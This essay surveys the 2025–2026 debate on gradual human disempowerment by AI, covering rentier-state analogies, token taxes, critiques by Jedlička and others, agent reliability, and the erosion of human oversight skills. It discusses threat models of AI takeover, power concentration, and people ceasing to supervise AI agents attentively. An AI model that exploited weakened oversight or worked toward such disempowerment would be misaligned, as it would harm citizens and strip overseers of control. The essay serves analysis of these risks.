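Some governments already depend very little on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares an economy run by AI with *rentier states* such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live mainly on income from a resource like oil. It argues that such states have little reason to look after their people, most of whom it describes as living in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly rich and give their citizens free health care and many government jobs.

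Saudis lack political power. They pay no income tax on their wages, and they can't vote out the king. In 2011, after protests had brought down the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt, King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and other benefits. So a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still pay a great deal to keep them quiet. But Abdullah had reason to fear an uprising, and oil money can only hire human police, who may refuse to shoot protesters. A ruler with machines for police might see less need to spend money on citizens.

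Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), found that it did. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered a large oilfield in 1969, and it still is. Alaska has no state income tax, gets much of its revenue from oil and pays residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and in 2018 a candidate who promised to restore it won the governorship. Norwegians and Alaskans had secure votes before the oil money arrived, which may be why they kept their influence over their governments.

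If so, the order of events matters for AI as well. The paper on token taxes proposes that governments tax AI now, while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. (A *token* is a small piece of text, the unit in which AI models process language.) But a government that relied on a token tax for its revenue would itself be a kind of rentier state. The tax would protect people only if they had a firm legal right to a share of the money and kept the voting power to defend it.

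### Would people let it happen?

A slow transition gives voters more chances to object. Americans would choose a president five times in a 20-year transition, but at most once in a three-year one. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a form of corporation for AI agents, responds to fears of disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

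That is probably true on paper, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that formal authority can outlast real influence. The paper doesn't treat delegation alone as a loss of power, because people often hand over decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules. A parliament that can switch off the AI in its tax office and still collect taxes has kept its power, but its legal right to switch the AI off is worth much less if doing so would leave the state unable to pay its soldiers.

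A different objection is that a small number of people would gain the power that citizens lost. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them. The leaders of the main states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were losing control, and there are few enough of these leaders to make a deal with one another. The notes' rough guess is that scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though developers have solved alignment, are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

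This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it gives little reason to worry less about seizures of power. The poorer half of American households owns about 1 percent of the country's shares, so income from capital would give most people very little influence. Even according to the notes, states would have less reason to serve their citizens. The disagreement is mostly about whether a few dozen people at the top would eventually lose control too.

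The same notes suggest leaving much of this problem for later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it and use AI to help fix it, whereas resistance to a coup or an AI takeover may come too late once the danger is obvious. But people also need enough leverage to act on what they understand, and they would be losing it in the meantime, which weakens the case for waiting.

Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) is more dismissive, though it calls the paper one of the smarter arguments of its kind. It questions whether humans were ever in control, and predicts that cheap copies of AI models will keep power spread out. It notes that one person already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against one person. It argues that AI systems in China and America would have no reason to collude against people, and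 predicts "checks and balances forever". But in Kulveit and colleagues' account, the damage comes from competition rather than collusion, because each company and government gains by replacing people before its rivals do. A lone individual is also safe today partly because employers, armies and politicians need millions of people like him.

### If people fight back

Jedlička's sociological critique in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is the most detailed. It examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many moderate harms from AI, such as manipulation, surveillance and economic instability, slowly weaken society until it collapses. Jedlička objects that both scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that the people in them watch their own decline and do almost nothing about it.

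Judging by history, people are unlikely to be so passive. English textile workers were smashing machines in 1811, almost two decades before the Swing riots, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička imagines that people whose income depends on AI might form a bloc of "AI-loyalists", opposed by "anti-AI radicals" who have lost their work or independence. The effects would also differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger social insurance, might absorb job losses more easily than the United States, and China's Communist Party could control both the technology and what people say about it.

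The fight might start before the technology arrives. Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of extremely advanced AI. If enough people believe that such AI is near, they may force governments to stop it, and their belief would then turn out to be wrong. The votes against data centres in November 2026 were a small, peaceful example of resistance, though they were mostly about local costs.

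Jedlička's argument makes gradual disempowerment look less likely, but the alternative, organised conflict between people who depend on AI and people who hate it, is not necessarily safer. That conflict could produce the disorder that a usurper needs, or a government might crush the revolt and come out stronger. Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest suddenly broke out. By then, people would have fewer ways to win, even though they had more reasons to revolt.

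### How long will AI need people?

Companies still supervise AI agents closely because the agents are unreliable. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of more than a hundred people who build AI agents. Of the deployed agents they could measure, 68 percent took at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and three-quarters of the teams relied mainly on people to check the work. On one test of real tax work, the best models were right on a single attempt 78 percent of the time, but right on five attempts in a row only 29 percent of the time. A tax office that needs the right answer every time still needs staff, so a ruler still needs their consent.

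This supports the view that dependence on people will last longer than Kulveit and colleagues fear. Skorburg thinks it also makes a sudden AI takeover unlikely for now, but warns that in the long run organisations will rebuild their work around AI to make it reliable, and may find this hard to undo. Waymo's driverless taxis took more than a decade to become reliable, starting on wide suburban roads in sunny weather. A ministry could similarly simplify its forms and procedures until software could handle them. By then, few people might remember how to do the work by hand.

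Evidence from workplaces is mixed. EconoTimes describes a study of more than 20 companies by a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Where companies used AI, employees did more supervising and less manual operation, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. That matters because supervisors are harder to ignore than unemployed people. But Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue that people who repeatedly have to approve an AI agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that after long use of automation they may lose the skills they need to supervise it. A company could therefore keep a person in every important job and still lose most of the protection that person provides.

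### The debate in 2026

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought the idea of gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October. Landymore (2026) followed up on the story in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, quoting Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates workplace robots and ranks gradual disempowerment as the top worry about AI. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in August 2025, David Duvenaud, one of the paper's six authors, put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 percent. The paper gives no probability or timetable.

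80,000 Hours is very uncertain how likely the scenario is and lists several reasons it may not be pressing, including that advanced AI may help people solve it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks the danger would remain even if the world survived the faster dangers, and knows of no good solution. Another of the paper's authors complains in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* that thoughtful people who are willing to discuss other AI risks keep avoiding this one, but admits that this is a subjective impression.

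Researchers have barely started to measure society-wide disempowerment. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for a different problem, how often AI could undermine users' own judgement, and found that the potential for this appeared to be increasing. The problems differ because a person can think clearly about politics and still have no influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind the analysis, describes the society-wide process as more permanent, structural and pervasive than anything that happens in one conversation.

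Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and its role in major corporate decisions, culture, policy and law. These figures would be more useful, although the paper doesn't specify what level should prompt action. A rising share would show only that people were handing over work, not whether they could take it back. Somebody would have to test that, for instance by making a ministry run for a week without its AI.

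### Speed and the capacity to respond

The danger depends less on the speed of change alone than on how that speed combines with a society's capacity to respond, its ability to notice a threat, agree on an answer and carry it out. Different writers fear different combinations of speed and capacity.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, Chan and colleagues, and Forethought mostly worry about fast change when the capacity to respond is weak. One company or state could pull far ahead, or upheaval could spread, before courts and rivals can react. Slowing down would help here if people used the time to prepare.

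Critics of the June 2026 US export controls worry about fast change when a state has strong capacity, because the state can respond so quickly that nobody has time to check whether its response is lawful.

Kapoor and colleagues hope for slow change with strong capacity, and Marginal Revolution expects it. Peterson's warning applies even in that case, because a later leader could learn to exploit orderly, well-documented AI procedures.

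Kulveit and colleagues fear that capacity could shrink during slow change, as do Kasirzadeh and Skorburg in different ways. Kapoor and colleagues worry about a milder version, in which institutions have decades to reform but don't. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a country can't rely on the capacity it starts with, because people's ability to correct their institutions depends partly on the leverage they are losing. Suppose better rules cut the yearly risk in the 20-year example by a tenth each year, but lost leverage raised it by a twentieth. The total risk would then be 6.0 percent, almost the same as in the three-year transition.
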